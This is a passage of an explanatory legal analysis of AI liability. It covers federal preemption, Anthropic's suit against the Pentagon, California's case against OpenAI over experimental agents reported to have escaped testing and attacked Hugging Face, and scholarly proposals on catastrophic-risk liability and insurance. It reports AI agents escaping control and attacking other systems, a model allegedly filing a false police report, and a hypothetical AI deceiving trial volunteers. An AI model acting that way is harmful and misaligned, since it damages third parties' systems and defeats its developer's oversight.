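The effect on litigation would depend on the wording. The House draft is aimed at state laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Negligence and consumer-protection law don't target AI, so a bereaved family could argue that its claim survives. A company would probably reply that a claim about how it trained a model has the same effect as a state rule on development. A federal duty of care could help plaintiffs if Congress let them sue for a breach, but it could leave them worse off if only officials could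 enforce it and state claims were barred.

For now, most private suits can continue. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Order Can’t Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* (2026), an opinion article by a technology lawyer, points out that the order doesn't prevent judges from applying existing product liability and copyright law. If preemption removed only the newer AI statutes, lawsuits under older laws would become more important.

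### Anthropic against the Pentagon

AI companies also need courts when officials treat them unlawfully. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic let it use the Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with the government and other military contractors.

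Anthropic sued on 9 March. Seventeen days later, Judge Rita Lin blocked the designation while the case continued, because she thought the government was probably punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. The case moved much faster than any of the major copyright cases, mostly because Anthropic asked for urgent relief and the main facts were already public. But in April a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused to suspend a related designation under a different statute. The litigation was still going on in June.

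The case shows a benefit of courts that Shavell's four considerations don't cover. A government that can regulate AI can also misuse its power, for example to punish a company for keeping a safety restriction. Judges can stop this because they are independent of the government, but that independence also lets them strike down rules that voters want.

### The two approaches side by side

Lawsuits and regulation work best when each makes up for the other's weaknesses. An author can learn whom to sue from a public summary of training data, and legislators can learn what to regulate from a lawsuit's documents. But a company that fears a lawsuit may hide its audit results, and a statute may leave enforcement to an agency that has no time for it. The table compares their records on AI so far.

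| | Litigation | Legislation and regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Weeks for an urgent order, but often years for a ruling on a new question | Weeks or less when a regulator already has the power, as with Italy's ban on ChatGPT, but years for a new statute |
| Coverage | The companies sued, and others that fear the same claim | Every company within the definition, though some decide for themselves that they are outside it |
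| Precision | Closely fits one set of facts, which may be unusual | Applies generally, but vague terms such as "materially influence" leave room for dispute |
| Cost | High for each case, with about as much spent on the process as victims receive | Spread over taxpayers and all the companies covered, including harmless ones |
| Information | Detailed internal documents, if the case reaches discovery and the judge lets the public see them | Less detailed reports from many more companies |
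| Durability | Precedents can last for decades, but settlements often expire and legislators can change the law | Lasts until legislators weaken it, a court strikes it down or federal law displaces it |

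## Can existing law reach AI agents that escape their developer's control?

Existing law can probably reach a company whose AI agents escape during its own tests, because a court can judge how people at the company ran the tests without deciding whether software can intend anything. No court seems to have ruled on such a case yet. California filed the most important such case against OpenAI on 16 November 2026, four days after the nonprofits asked the same San Francisco court to freeze frontier development.

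In July 2026, experimental OpenAI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Other incidents have since come to light, and *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI has warned dozens of organisations that its agents entered their systems.

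In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office makes four main allegations:

- OpenAI admitted to the office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.
- In the weeks before the July attack, the company ignored or missed signs that agents had got out and were misusing other people's computers.
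- It assured customers and the public that it tested its models in secure environments with robust monitoring, and this was misleading.
- It answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

The 80 incidents may not be equally serious. OpenAI says most of the cases it has identified were of low severity and had little or no impact, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026). *California sued OpenAI* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), an analysis written by ChatGPT, says OpenAI had made 27 of the incidents public by the time of the suit. If that is right, most of the evidence about their severity is still inside the company.

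### Why California doesn't accuse OpenAI of hacking

Computer crime law would be the obvious choice if an OpenAI employee, rather than an AI agent, had broken into Hugging Face. It generally requires that somebody knowingly gained access without permission, but nobody at OpenAI seems to have wanted the attack or known about it at the time, and a program can't be a defendant. Bot Mutiny reports that a legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law, and that OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. The nonprofit will have to persuade a judge that knowing an experiment is dangerous amounts to knowing about the break-in. Such a ruling could also create legal trouble for ordinary customers whose agents access systems without permission.

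California also has a law specifically for frontier models, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Since January 2026, it has required large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Developers must also report certain incidents, but a loss of control generally counts only if it causes death or injury, and nobody seems to have been hurt in July. The state hasn't brought a separate count under the act, although it could argue that a breach of the act was also an unlawful business practice.

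California relies instead on its Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance. Neither requires the state to prove that anyone at OpenAI intended an attack. OpenAI's best defences in the chatbot cases are also less useful here, because it would struggle to argue that attacking another company's computers is free speech.

### Unfair competition

The Unfair Competition Law forbids business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. To prove that a practice is fraudulent, the state must show that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive people, but it doesn't have to show that the company meant to deceive them or that anyone lost money.

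This looks like the state's easiest claim, because the state can compare what OpenAI promised with what it did. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks, called for continuous and robust monitoring. California alleges that the company never put this in place, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026).

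The weak point is showing whom these statements deceived. Someone who uses ChatGPT to plan meals has probably never read a policy about internal testing and wouldn't have cancelled a subscription over it. A bank that gives OpenAI access to its systems is a much better example, but OpenAI has fewer customers like that. The state also alleges that OpenAI has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. The warnings help to prove that the company knew the danger, but they make it harder to argue that the public thought there wasn't any.

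California can also argue that the testing was unfair, whatever OpenAI told people about it. The state's appeal courts disagree about the test for unfairness, but a common one weighs a practice's harm against its usefulness. California alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes its models' safeguards during experiments. OpenAI can reasonably answer that a model trained to refuse an attack shows researchers little about whether it could carry one out. But this doesn't justify testing the model in an environment it can escape, because removing its safeguards makes containment more important.

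An unlawful practice is one that breaks some other law. If that law is a computer crime statute, this route may raise the problem of intent again.

### What counts as a violation?

California has sued OpenAI Group PBC and its nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation. Each defendant faces a civil penalty of up to $2,500 per violation, so the total depends almost entirely on what the judge counts as a violation. The number of misled consumers below is an assumption. The figures for the agents and their actions are the state's, as reported by Headwaters Wire.

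| One violation for each | Number | Maximum per defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Loss-of-control incident | 80 | $200,000 |
| Agent that attacked Hugging Face | about 700 | $1.75 million |
| Hostile action in that attack | about 17,600 | $44 million |
| Misled consumer | 10 million | $25 billion |

The first sum would hardly affect OpenAI, while the last would be among the largest penalties any company has ever faced. Judges can set the amount per violation below $2,500, and they consider how serious the conduct was and what the defendant can afford, so $25 billion is very unlikely. But California courts have counted violations in ways that produce large totals. In 2020 a judge found about 275,000 violations in Johnson & Johnson's marketing of pelvic mesh implants and imposed a penalty of $1,250 for each. The judge reached that count largely by estimating how many misleading communications had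 gone out. An appeals court later cut the total from $344 million to $302 million because the state hadn't proved what sales staff told doctors in conversation.

If the judge in the OpenAI case counts the same way, the company could pay far more for its reassuring statements than for the attack. This gives the state a financial reason to focus on advertising and blog posts, although better containment would do more for the public.

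According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the risky practices. Those profits would be hard to calculate because OpenAI wasn't selling the experimental models, so an accountant would have to work out how much of its earnings from later products came from skimping on monitoring.

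### Public nuisance

A classic public nuisance is a factory polluting a river or a landowner blocking a road. In California, the state must show that the defendant created or helped create the nuisance, that the nuisance substantially and unreasonably interferes with a public right, and that it affects a community or a considerable number of people. The state doesn't have to identify each victim. It can't collect damages in a public nuisance suit, but a judge can order the defendant to end the nuisance or pay to clean it up.

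California argues that OpenAI's testing threatens any computer connected to the internet, and that governments, businesses and the public shouldn't have to pay to protect themselves from it. The number of escapes matters a great deal to this argument, because more than 80 suggest that there will be others, whereas a single escape could be an accident that OpenAI has since dealt with.

Whether OpenAI interfered with a *common* right is less clear. A break-in violates the rights of whoever owns the computer, so even fifty break-ins may be only separate private wrongs. California's best reply is probably that an attack on shared services resembles blocking a road, because so much of daily life now depends on connected computers. Hugging Face and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, fit that argument better than a private company's employee records would.

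OpenAI can also argue that it has already ended any nuisance by strengthening its safeguards. A judge can forbid a threatened nuisance before it does harm, but needs evidence that the threat is real. California may have trouble producing that evidence without the records it accuses OpenAI of withholding.

### Tobacco, opioids, guns and lead paint

States and cities have mostly brought public nuisance claims against companies that sell dangerous products, and have often done better in settlements than in court.

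When states sued the tobacco companies in the 1990s, nuisance was one of their claims. A federal judge dismissed Texas's nuisance claim in 1997. The companies settled with Texas anyway, and in 1998 they agreed to pay 46 other states at least $206 billion over 25 years and to stop using cartoons and most outdoor advertising. The settlements changed how companies sold cigarettes but did not resolve whether selling them was a nuisance.

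Courts ruled both ways in the opioid cases. In 2019 an Oklahoma judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $465 million for its part in the addiction crisis, but the state's supreme court reversed the ruling two years later. The court held that nuisance law doesn't cover making, marketing and selling a legal product, partly because a manufacturer can't control what happens to a drug after selling it. Four drug makers won a similar case in California that same month. But in 2022 a federal judge in San Francisco held the pharmacy chain Walgreens liable for a public nuisance, and the company settled for $230 million. Nationwide, opioid settlements have passed $50 billion.

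Suits against gunmakers have been the least successful. Indiana's supreme court let the city of Gary's nuisance claim proceed in 2003, but the Illinois Supreme Court rejected Chicago's in 2004 and doubted that there was a public right to be free from the danger of other people's crimes. Congress shielded the industry from most such suits in 2005, and Indiana's legislature passed a law to end Gary's case in 2024.

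The most useful precedent for California is a 2017 ruling on lead paint. A state appeal court held that three companies had helped create a public nuisance by promoting lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. The companies settled for $305 million in 2019. Trial judges throughout California must follow the ruling unless another of the state's appeal courts disagrees with it, so the San Francisco court can't simply adopt Oklahoma's view.

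California's case against OpenAI is stronger than these product cases in one important way. OpenAI was running the agents itself, for its own purposes, and hadn't sold them to anybody, so it resembles the factory owner more than the gunmaker. But the harm so far is much smaller. Lead paint was still on the walls of many homes decades after the companies had promoted it, whereas Hugging Face seems to have recovered from the July attack.

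The argument about control would be weaker if a customer's agent caused the damage, since OpenAI could blame the customer's instructions. The Florida Department of Legal Affairs also calls ChatGPT a public nuisance in its June suit over harm to consumers. That claim is closer to the opioid cases because it concerns a product people chose to use.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI says that since July it has published a detailed technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, notified affected organisations, strengthened safeguards across its research systems and set up a framework for disclosing further cases. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, quotes the company as saying that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

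According to Bot Mutiny, the BBC reports that Anthropic, Google and Meta have also said their models staged similar attacks. The four nonprofits allege in their own suit that an Anthropic model sent a false report to the Philadelphia police (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission is also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other labs.

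But a failing can be unreasonable even if it is common. In 1932 a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most other tugs had no radios either, but the judges thought a whole industry could be too slow to adopt an obvious precaution. OpenAI would do better to show that no lab knows how to prevent such escapes, although that could lead a judge to ask why any of them run the experiments.

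The reports that OpenAI published are harder to judge, because they are what a responsible company ought to produce but also give plaintiffs evidence. Bernard and Hendrix report that the eight states that sued in October cite OpenAI's own admissions about the July incident. California's rules of evidence generally stop a plaintiff from using improvements made after an accident to prove earlier carelessness, but they give less protection to what a company writes about the causes. Other labs may therefore decide to publish less. California counters this by also attacking OpenAI for withholding information, so publishing less also carries legal risk.

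OpenAI made these changes before California sued, so the suit can't have caused them. The attack, the publicity and the state investigation that Bonta announced in September are more likely causes.

### Records, Iowa's suit and the 2025 agreement

State attorneys general had begun preparing for litigation long before November. In August 2026 they demanded that OpenAI keep its records of the incident. The demand mattered because logs from hundreds of agents take up a lot of space, and a company might routinely delete them. A company that destroys relevant evidence when it has reason to expect a lawsuit risks penalties in court. In some courts, a judge can tell jurors to assume that the missing records would have hurt the company's case.

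California followed with a subpoena on 30 September and alleges that OpenAI "failed to substantially comply", Headwaters Wire reports. OpenAI says it has been transparent and responsive. An inadequate response to a subpoena doesn't prove unfair competition or a nuisance. But the suit gives the state another way to get the records, because OpenAI will have to take part in discovery if the case survives its early stages.

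Iowa was the first state to bring a claim specifically about testing. All eight states that sued on 14 October raised concerns about rogue agents, but according to Bernard and Hendrix, only Iowa added a separate count over OpenAI's tests of autonomous agents. Iowa may find it harder than California to show that its residents had any connection to tests run elsewhere. If both states' claims survive, two judges could disagree about how OpenAI must run its laboratory.

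California has an advantage over Iowa. A charity controls OpenAI, so the company needed California's attorney general not to oppose its 2025 restructuring. It signed a binding agreement that included security commitments and an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). California hasn't sued for breach, but it could threaten to, and a judge would find it much easier to compare a company's conduct with a written promise than to decide whether experiments on a computer network are a nuisance. The agreement may be less useful for internal tests than for products, because the committee's strongest power is to stop a model's release, and OpenAI hadn't released the models behind the July attack.

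### What could a judge order?

California wants an injunction that would change how OpenAI tests its models. A judge could require specific precautions, such as letting outside specialists try to defeat OpenAI's containment before a risky experiment, assigning staff who can stop the experiment at any time, keeping complete logs, and reporting every escape to the state within a day. An order simply to "test safely" would be too vague to enforce, and an order never to lose control of an agent might be impossible to obey.

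If the judge fined OpenAI for each escape it reported, the company would be discouraged from looking for escapes. Suppose that agents escape 20 times a year and OpenAI detects and reports 10 of these escapes. With better monitoring, it might detect and report 18, and would pay more in fines although its tests were no more dangerous. It would be better to fine OpenAI for escapes that it failed to detect or report, which others might discover, as Hugging Face did in July.

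A judge lacks the time and knowledge to review experiments that change every week, but could appoint someone who has both. When Microsoft settled its antitrust case with the US government in the early 2000s, three technical experts got access to its source code and spent years checking that the company obeyed the terms. Guidehouse did similar checks on Meta's housing advertisements. Researchers from the AI evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research would be suitable, and according to Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, they have already investigated aspects of the July incident.

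Microsoft and Meta both agreed to supervision. OpenAI may prefer to agree too, because a settlement would avoid a public nuisance ruling that every other state could cite.

The nonprofits' proposed order would be much harder to supervise. They want the court to forbid five developers from building or deploying systems more capable than their best ones on 12 November 2026, and to ban AI that conducts research on more capable AI by itself. A judge would have to decide whether a model that is better at mathematics but worse at coding is "more capable". The nonprofits must also show that they lost money or property, which the state does not have to do. Swenson reports that they say they had to divert resources from other work. California's supreme court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023. Even if that gets them into court, Hetzscholdt points out that proving AI is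 dangerous would not establish that a judge has the power to suspend its development.

There seem to be no reports that California has asked for a temporary order, so OpenAI can keep testing while the case continues. The company stopped training its most capable models on 25 September but, according to the state's complaint, started again six days later.

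## Could liability deter harms too large to compensate?

OpenAI can easily afford to pay for what its agents did to Hugging Face. But if escaped agents disabled a power grid, or a chatbot helped someone release a dangerous virus, the losses could exceed everything the developer owns. The threat of a lawsuit would give the developer some reason to be careful, but much less than the danger justifies. The main proposals for strengthening this incentive rely on smaller accidents happening first, or on somebody other than a court watching the developer closely.

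### The judgment-proof problem

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analyses what happens when a company could cause more harm than it can pay for.

Suppose a developer worth $50 billion is about to release a model that has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion loss. The expected cost to everyone else is $10 billion. But the developer can lose only its $50 billion, so its expected liability is $0.5 billion, or 5% of the true cost. This distorts two decisions:

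- The developer will release the model if it expects to earn more than $0.5 billion, even if the benefits to society are well below $10 billion.
- It will spend too little on safety. A precaution that cost $1 billion and halved the risk would save other people $5 billion, but would save the developer only $0.25 billion.

The problem is smaller for a company worth trillions of dollars, such as Google's parent, Alphabet. But a rich company can put its riskiest work in a subsidiary with few assets, and courts only sometimes make the parent pay. Some disasters would also leave no working courts, or nobody alive to sue.

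### Weil's proposal

The law professor Gabriel Weil wants courts to charge developers for catastrophic risks while they can still pay. He starts from strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. American law already applies this rule to "abnormally dangerous" activities. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger.

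Strict liability alone doesn't solve the judgment-proof problem, so Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, adds a new kind of punitive damages. Juries would award them after smaller accidents that suggest something much worse could have happened. He gives an example in a podcast interview, Filan (2024), *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*. An AI system running a clinical trial can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into joining, and a few hundred suffer nasty side effects. The developer can compensate them. But when it released the system, it couldn't have been confident that any failure would be so limited, so the jury would also make it pay for the disasters it had risked.

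For the $50 billion developer, ordinary liability leaves $9.5 billion of the expected cost uncovered. Punitive damages must make up that sum on average, so the award in each warning case is $9.5 billion divided by the chance of such a case. The table leaves out ordinary damages and assumes that a warning case and the catastrophe don't both happen.

| Chance of a warning case | Award needed | Most the developer could pay | Share of the $10 billion it would bear |
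|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $19 billion | $50 billion | 100% |
| 19% | $50 billion | $50 billion | 100% |
| 10% | $95 billion | $50 billion | 55% |
| 1% | $950 billion | $50 billion | 10% |

Below 19%, the developer can't pay the full award. The proposal would still help a lot at 10%, raising the developer's share of the expected cost from 5% to 55%.

### Would warning cases happen, and would courts punish them?

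Weil concedes in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that his plan works poorly if developers expect few warning cases. He argues that these cases don't have to happen, as long as developers expect them and take precautions. California's claim that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times suggests that near misses are common. But most of those incidents apparently did little or no damage, so few would give anyone a reason to sue.

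A developer might also prevent the small accidents without reducing the large risk. For example, it could train its model never to deceive trial volunteers without changing whatever made the model willing to deceive people. Weil proposes awarding more damages when the precautions that would have prevented the small accident would also have reduced the catastrophic risk. That is the right principle, but applying it requires knowing which small failures have the same causes as large ones, which researchers often don't know.

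Juries would have to estimate the risk too. Weil expects experts to testify for each side, and thinks errors are tolerable if they don't consistently favour one side. But the experts could disagree widely. At a 50% chance of a warning case, the right award would be $19 billion if the chance of the $1 trillion loss was 1%, but $190 million if it was 0.01%. Jurors who have just heard from injured people may tend to believe the higher figure.

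Existing law is a more immediate obstacle. American courts generally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Supreme Court has said they should rarely be ten or more times the actual harm. If a warning case did $100 million of harm, an award of $19 billion would be 190 times the harm, while an award of nine times the harm would be $900 million. The closest precedent for Weil's proposal is a 1993 case in which the Supreme Court upheld punitive damages 526 times the actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the victim millions. But the court was considering potential harm to the party suing, rather than to the whole world.

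Weil doesn't expect judges to make these changes by themselves. He hopes legislators will, although he admits that their reforms to this area of law almost always make suing harder. He thinks they may be more willing if the alternative is a pause or ban on AI development.

An economic model by Chen et al. partly supports the idea. In the model, making companies pay more than the actual harm in ordinary accidents can leave society better off, but liability can't produce the ideal amount of research on reducing extreme risks, and regulation can do better.

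### Strict liability or negligence?

Weil prefers strict liability because he thinks judges ask too narrow a question in negligence cases. If an SUV hits a pedestrian, they ask whether the driver was drunk or texting, not whether the trip was worth the risk. Similarly, in *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), he expects judges to ask whether a developer used established safety techniques, not whether it should have built the system at all.

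Ramakrishnan disagrees in a 2026 article, *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*. Pennsylvania's supreme court held in 2014, for instance, that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use. A developer that said it couldn't predict or prevent its model's dangerous behaviour would invite the jury to ask why it released the model.

Ramakrishnan also argues, as Shavell did in 1986, that negligence gives a company near bankruptcy a better incentive to take precautions than strict liability does. Suppose the precaution that halves the risk costs $0.4 billion. Under strict liability, the developer won't buy it, because it reduces the developer's expected liability by only $0.25 billion. Under negligence, the developer will buy it if judges accept that it amounts to reasonable care, because it then removes the whole $0.5 billion of expected liability.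 Negligence reduces the judgment-proof problem but doesn't solve it, because the developer still won't pay $1 billion for a precaution that would save other people $5 billion.

Either kind of liability can also increase risk, by discouraging safety tests and by tempting a developer that already expects ruinous damages to take even bigger risks, because only a huge success could save it. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for developers that fail to look for harm, disclose it or hire independent investigators, and in some cases personal liability for their directors. But he doubts these measures would be enough, and concludes that somebody independent must check developers' precautions before a disaster. In 2024 he thought detailed regulation might be premature, but he changed his mind because dangerous capabilities are now emerging.

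*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) replied to an earlier article by Ramakrishnan and two co-authors that treated liability mostly as a stopgap until regulation arrived. Weil mainly argued that liability directly addresses the central problem, the risks created by training and deploying frontier AI. He had also told Filan that governments don't know which precautions would make AI safe, so the law should give developers a reason to find out. This argument is persuasive for harms a developer can pay for. When a harm would exceed what the developer can pay, the developer may know which precautions to take and still have too little reason to take them.

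### Proving what caused a disaster

In a negligence case, victims must connect the disaster both to a particular model and to its developer's carelessness. If the developer skipped a safety test and someone later used the model in a cyberattack, the victims must show that the test would probably have prevented the attack. Weil considers this burden another reason for strict liability.

Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the rules when strict proof of causation would defeat a whole group of deserving plaintiffs, as they did for people with cancers caused by asbestos. In 1980 California's supreme court let women harmed by DES, a drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy, recover damages from its manufacturers in proportion to their market shares, because nobody could tell which company had made which pills. However, AI models aren't essentially identical, as the pills were. An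 attacker might also have used three chatbots and a textbook, and might have succeeded without any of them.

The harm must also be of a foreseeable kind, and whether it is depends on how broadly a judge describes it. Developers have warned for years that agents could escape and attack computers, but they probably couldn't have predicted the exact route an agent would take.

### Misuse and open-weight models

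When someone uses a model to commit a crime, the developer can blame the criminal. RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a 2024 guide by Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey, covers models that people use to inflict harm as well as those that cause it directly. A developer that carelessly makes a foreseeable crime easier can be liable for negligence. Strict liability is less likely to apply, because courts have generally refused to impose it on companies that sell dangerous things, such as guns, to people who misuse them.

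Strict liability for misuse also faces a good objection. A model that finds software flaws helps attackers exploit them, but it also helps defenders fix them. A developer that had to pay for every attack, but earned little from the attacks its model prevented, might withhold a useful tool. Weil would subsidise the benefits separately. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy wouldn't change the decision about a particular risky feature, and that it would be very hard for officials to design a subsidy for each feature.

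Liability is harder to apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The developer can't monitor their use or withdraw them, and others can remove their safeguards. A company that keeps its model on its own servers may have logs showing that an attacker used it, but victims of an open model may never learn which model was used. A developer can therefore reduce its chance of being sued by choosing the riskier kind of release. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence law partly corrects this, since releasing a dangerous model openly without a good reason could itself be careless. Even then, the developer may be too small to pay the damages, or may be foreign and ignore the judgment, as Clearview has ignored European fines.

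### Contracts and suits before any harm

Many technology companies' terms of use require disputes to go to private arbitration and rule out class actions. *How Should AI Liability Work* notes that courts still generally enforce disclaimers of liability in software contracts, unlike those for physical products. Such terms would matter little after a catastrophe, because most victims would never have agreed to them. But the people hurt in small accidents will often be users, so the terms could keep out of court many cases that would have served as warnings.

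Suing before anyone is hurt is also difficult. A negligence claim requires an actual injury. In federal court, a person can seek an injunction against a sufficiently imminent harm, but can't get damages for the risk alone. A 1% chance of disaster at some unknown time might not count as imminent. State courts set their own rules and can stop some threatened harms under public nuisance law, which is why California and the four nonprofits are relying on that law. Some states also let people exposed to toxic chemicals recover the cost of medical tests before they fall ill. By analogy, a hospital might claim the cost of protecting its network from escaped agents, though this would be a new use of the idea.

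### Could insurers make developers careful?

Weil would also require developers to buy liability insurance, with more cover for more dangerous models. A developer whose managers dismissed catastrophic risk would then have to convince an insurer with its own money at stake that the risk was low.

The size of the insurance market limits this idea. Weil puts the largest available policies at around $10 billion. At $10 million per life, roughly the value US regulators use, one such policy would cover 1,000 deaths. In the example, a $10 billion policy would raise what victims could collect from $50 billion to $60 billion, which is 6% of their losses.

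Developers have little reason to buy liability insurance voluntarily. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 who bought $100,000 of insurance would spend seven-tenths of the premium on losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. Mandatory insurance solves that problem, but Shavell shows that it makes people more careful only if the insurer can observe their precautions and adjust the price. Otherwise they have no financial reason to take care, because they pay the same whatever they do. A $10 billion policy could therefore make a developer more careless about smaller accidents. An insurer can check whether a developer hired outside testers, but will find it much harder to judge whether a new model is safe.

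Requiring developers to hold enough money themselves would avoid this, but Shavell (2005) warns in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that such rules can exclude companies that should be allowed to operate. Few companies could show they had $1 trillion, and a small developer with an unusually safe model would have to close.

The spread of AI exclusions suggests that, for now, insurers are more interested in avoiding AI risks than in policing them. But most policies still didn't mention AI in September, according to *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026). These policies may cover an AI accident, but a company might have to sue its insurer to find out. Sellers reports that Anthropic's stock market filing also disclosed uncapped indemnities, promises to cover other parties' losses without limit.

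In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, Allen (2026) wants the government to help build a proper AI insurance market. Without one, compulsory cover for catastrophic risks would effectively ban the models that needed it. Weil accepts a similar result for laboratories that do dangerous virus research, saying that if a lab can't afford to insure its work, perhaps it shouldn't do it.

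### A compensation pool like the nuclear industry's

The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each nuclear plant now carries $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor. The insurance and contributions together provide roughly $16 billion, and the law caps the industry's liability at about that amount. Congress would decide how to deal with any further losses.

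If ten AI developers each promised $10 billion, victims could collect $100 billion, twice what the developer in the example could pay alone. The developers would also have a reason to watch one another. American nuclear operators have inspected each other's plants since the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, partly because they feared another accident could ruin them all.

But a pool could weaken the incentive for the company that creates the risk to prevent harm. If ten members shared the cost equally, the one responsible would pay only $10 billion of the $100 billion. Congress could prevent this by requiring that company to exhaust its own assets first. A limit on liability would be harder to justify, because a company would have no financial reason to prevent harm beyond the limit. Weil points out that the United States relies mainly on strict regulation to keep nuclear plants safe. A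 pool for AI would probably do more to compensate victims than to prevent accidents.

### Safe harbours and published safety frameworks

A safe harbour protects a company from some lawsuits if it meets an approved standard. RAND's *Tort Liability and Governance for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a summary of a panel discussion, lists it among six tools. A developer with this protection would have less reason to fear that its own test results would end up in court. But suppose the standard cuts the risk of the $1 trillion loss from 1% to 0.5%. The remaining risk costs other people $5 billion on average, and the developer no longer has any legal reason to reduce it.

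California's SB 813, a 2025 bill, would have offered legal protection to developers certified by state-supervised private bodies. The RISE Act, a federal bill from the same year, would protect developers from some suits over products used by professionals such as doctors and lawyers, provided the developers published technical information about those products. Neither bill seems to have become law.

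Published safety frameworks can instead help plaintiffs. California, and later New York, passed laws requiring the largest developers to publish them. Neither law lets individuals sue for a breach, but a plaintiff in a negligence case could cite a broken promise as evidence of carelessness. This would work best if the frameworks contained specific promises, such as a test that a model must pass before release. But the risk that promises will be used in court gives developers a reason to keep them vague, so regulators would need to insist on detail.

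### What the law says now

The EU has chosen strict product liability. Its new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, and it expressly covers software, including AI. Judges can order companies to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes it too hard to prove that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, judges can presume it once the victim shows that it is likely. The directive also stops member states from capping total damages, which they could previously do at as little as €70 million.

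The directive has several gaps that matter for large disasters. Only individuals can claim, mainly for injury, damaged property and lost data, so a bank couldn't recover its losses from a cyberattack under it. Free and open-source software supplied non-commercially is exempt. A model that escaped during internal testing would probably not be covered either, because nobody had put it on the market.

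The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people who had to prove a company was at fault. It would have let judges presume that the company's fault caused what its AI did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, so these claims still depend on each country's law.

The United States has no general law on AI liability. The AI LEAD Act, introduced in the Senate in 2025, would let people bring product liability claims against AI developers in federal court. Weil helped design Rhode Island's SB 358, which covers cases where an AI system does something that would be wrongful if a person did it. If a user told an agent to start a profitable business and it secretly stole people's identities, the developer would be liable unless the user or a company that had modified the system intended or could have foreseen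 the theft. Neither bill seems to have become law.

California has made a smaller change with AB 316, in force since January 2026, which bars a company from defending itself by arguing that its AI acted autonomously. Plaintiffs must still prove the rest of their case, and the law doesn't address damages that exceed a company's assets.
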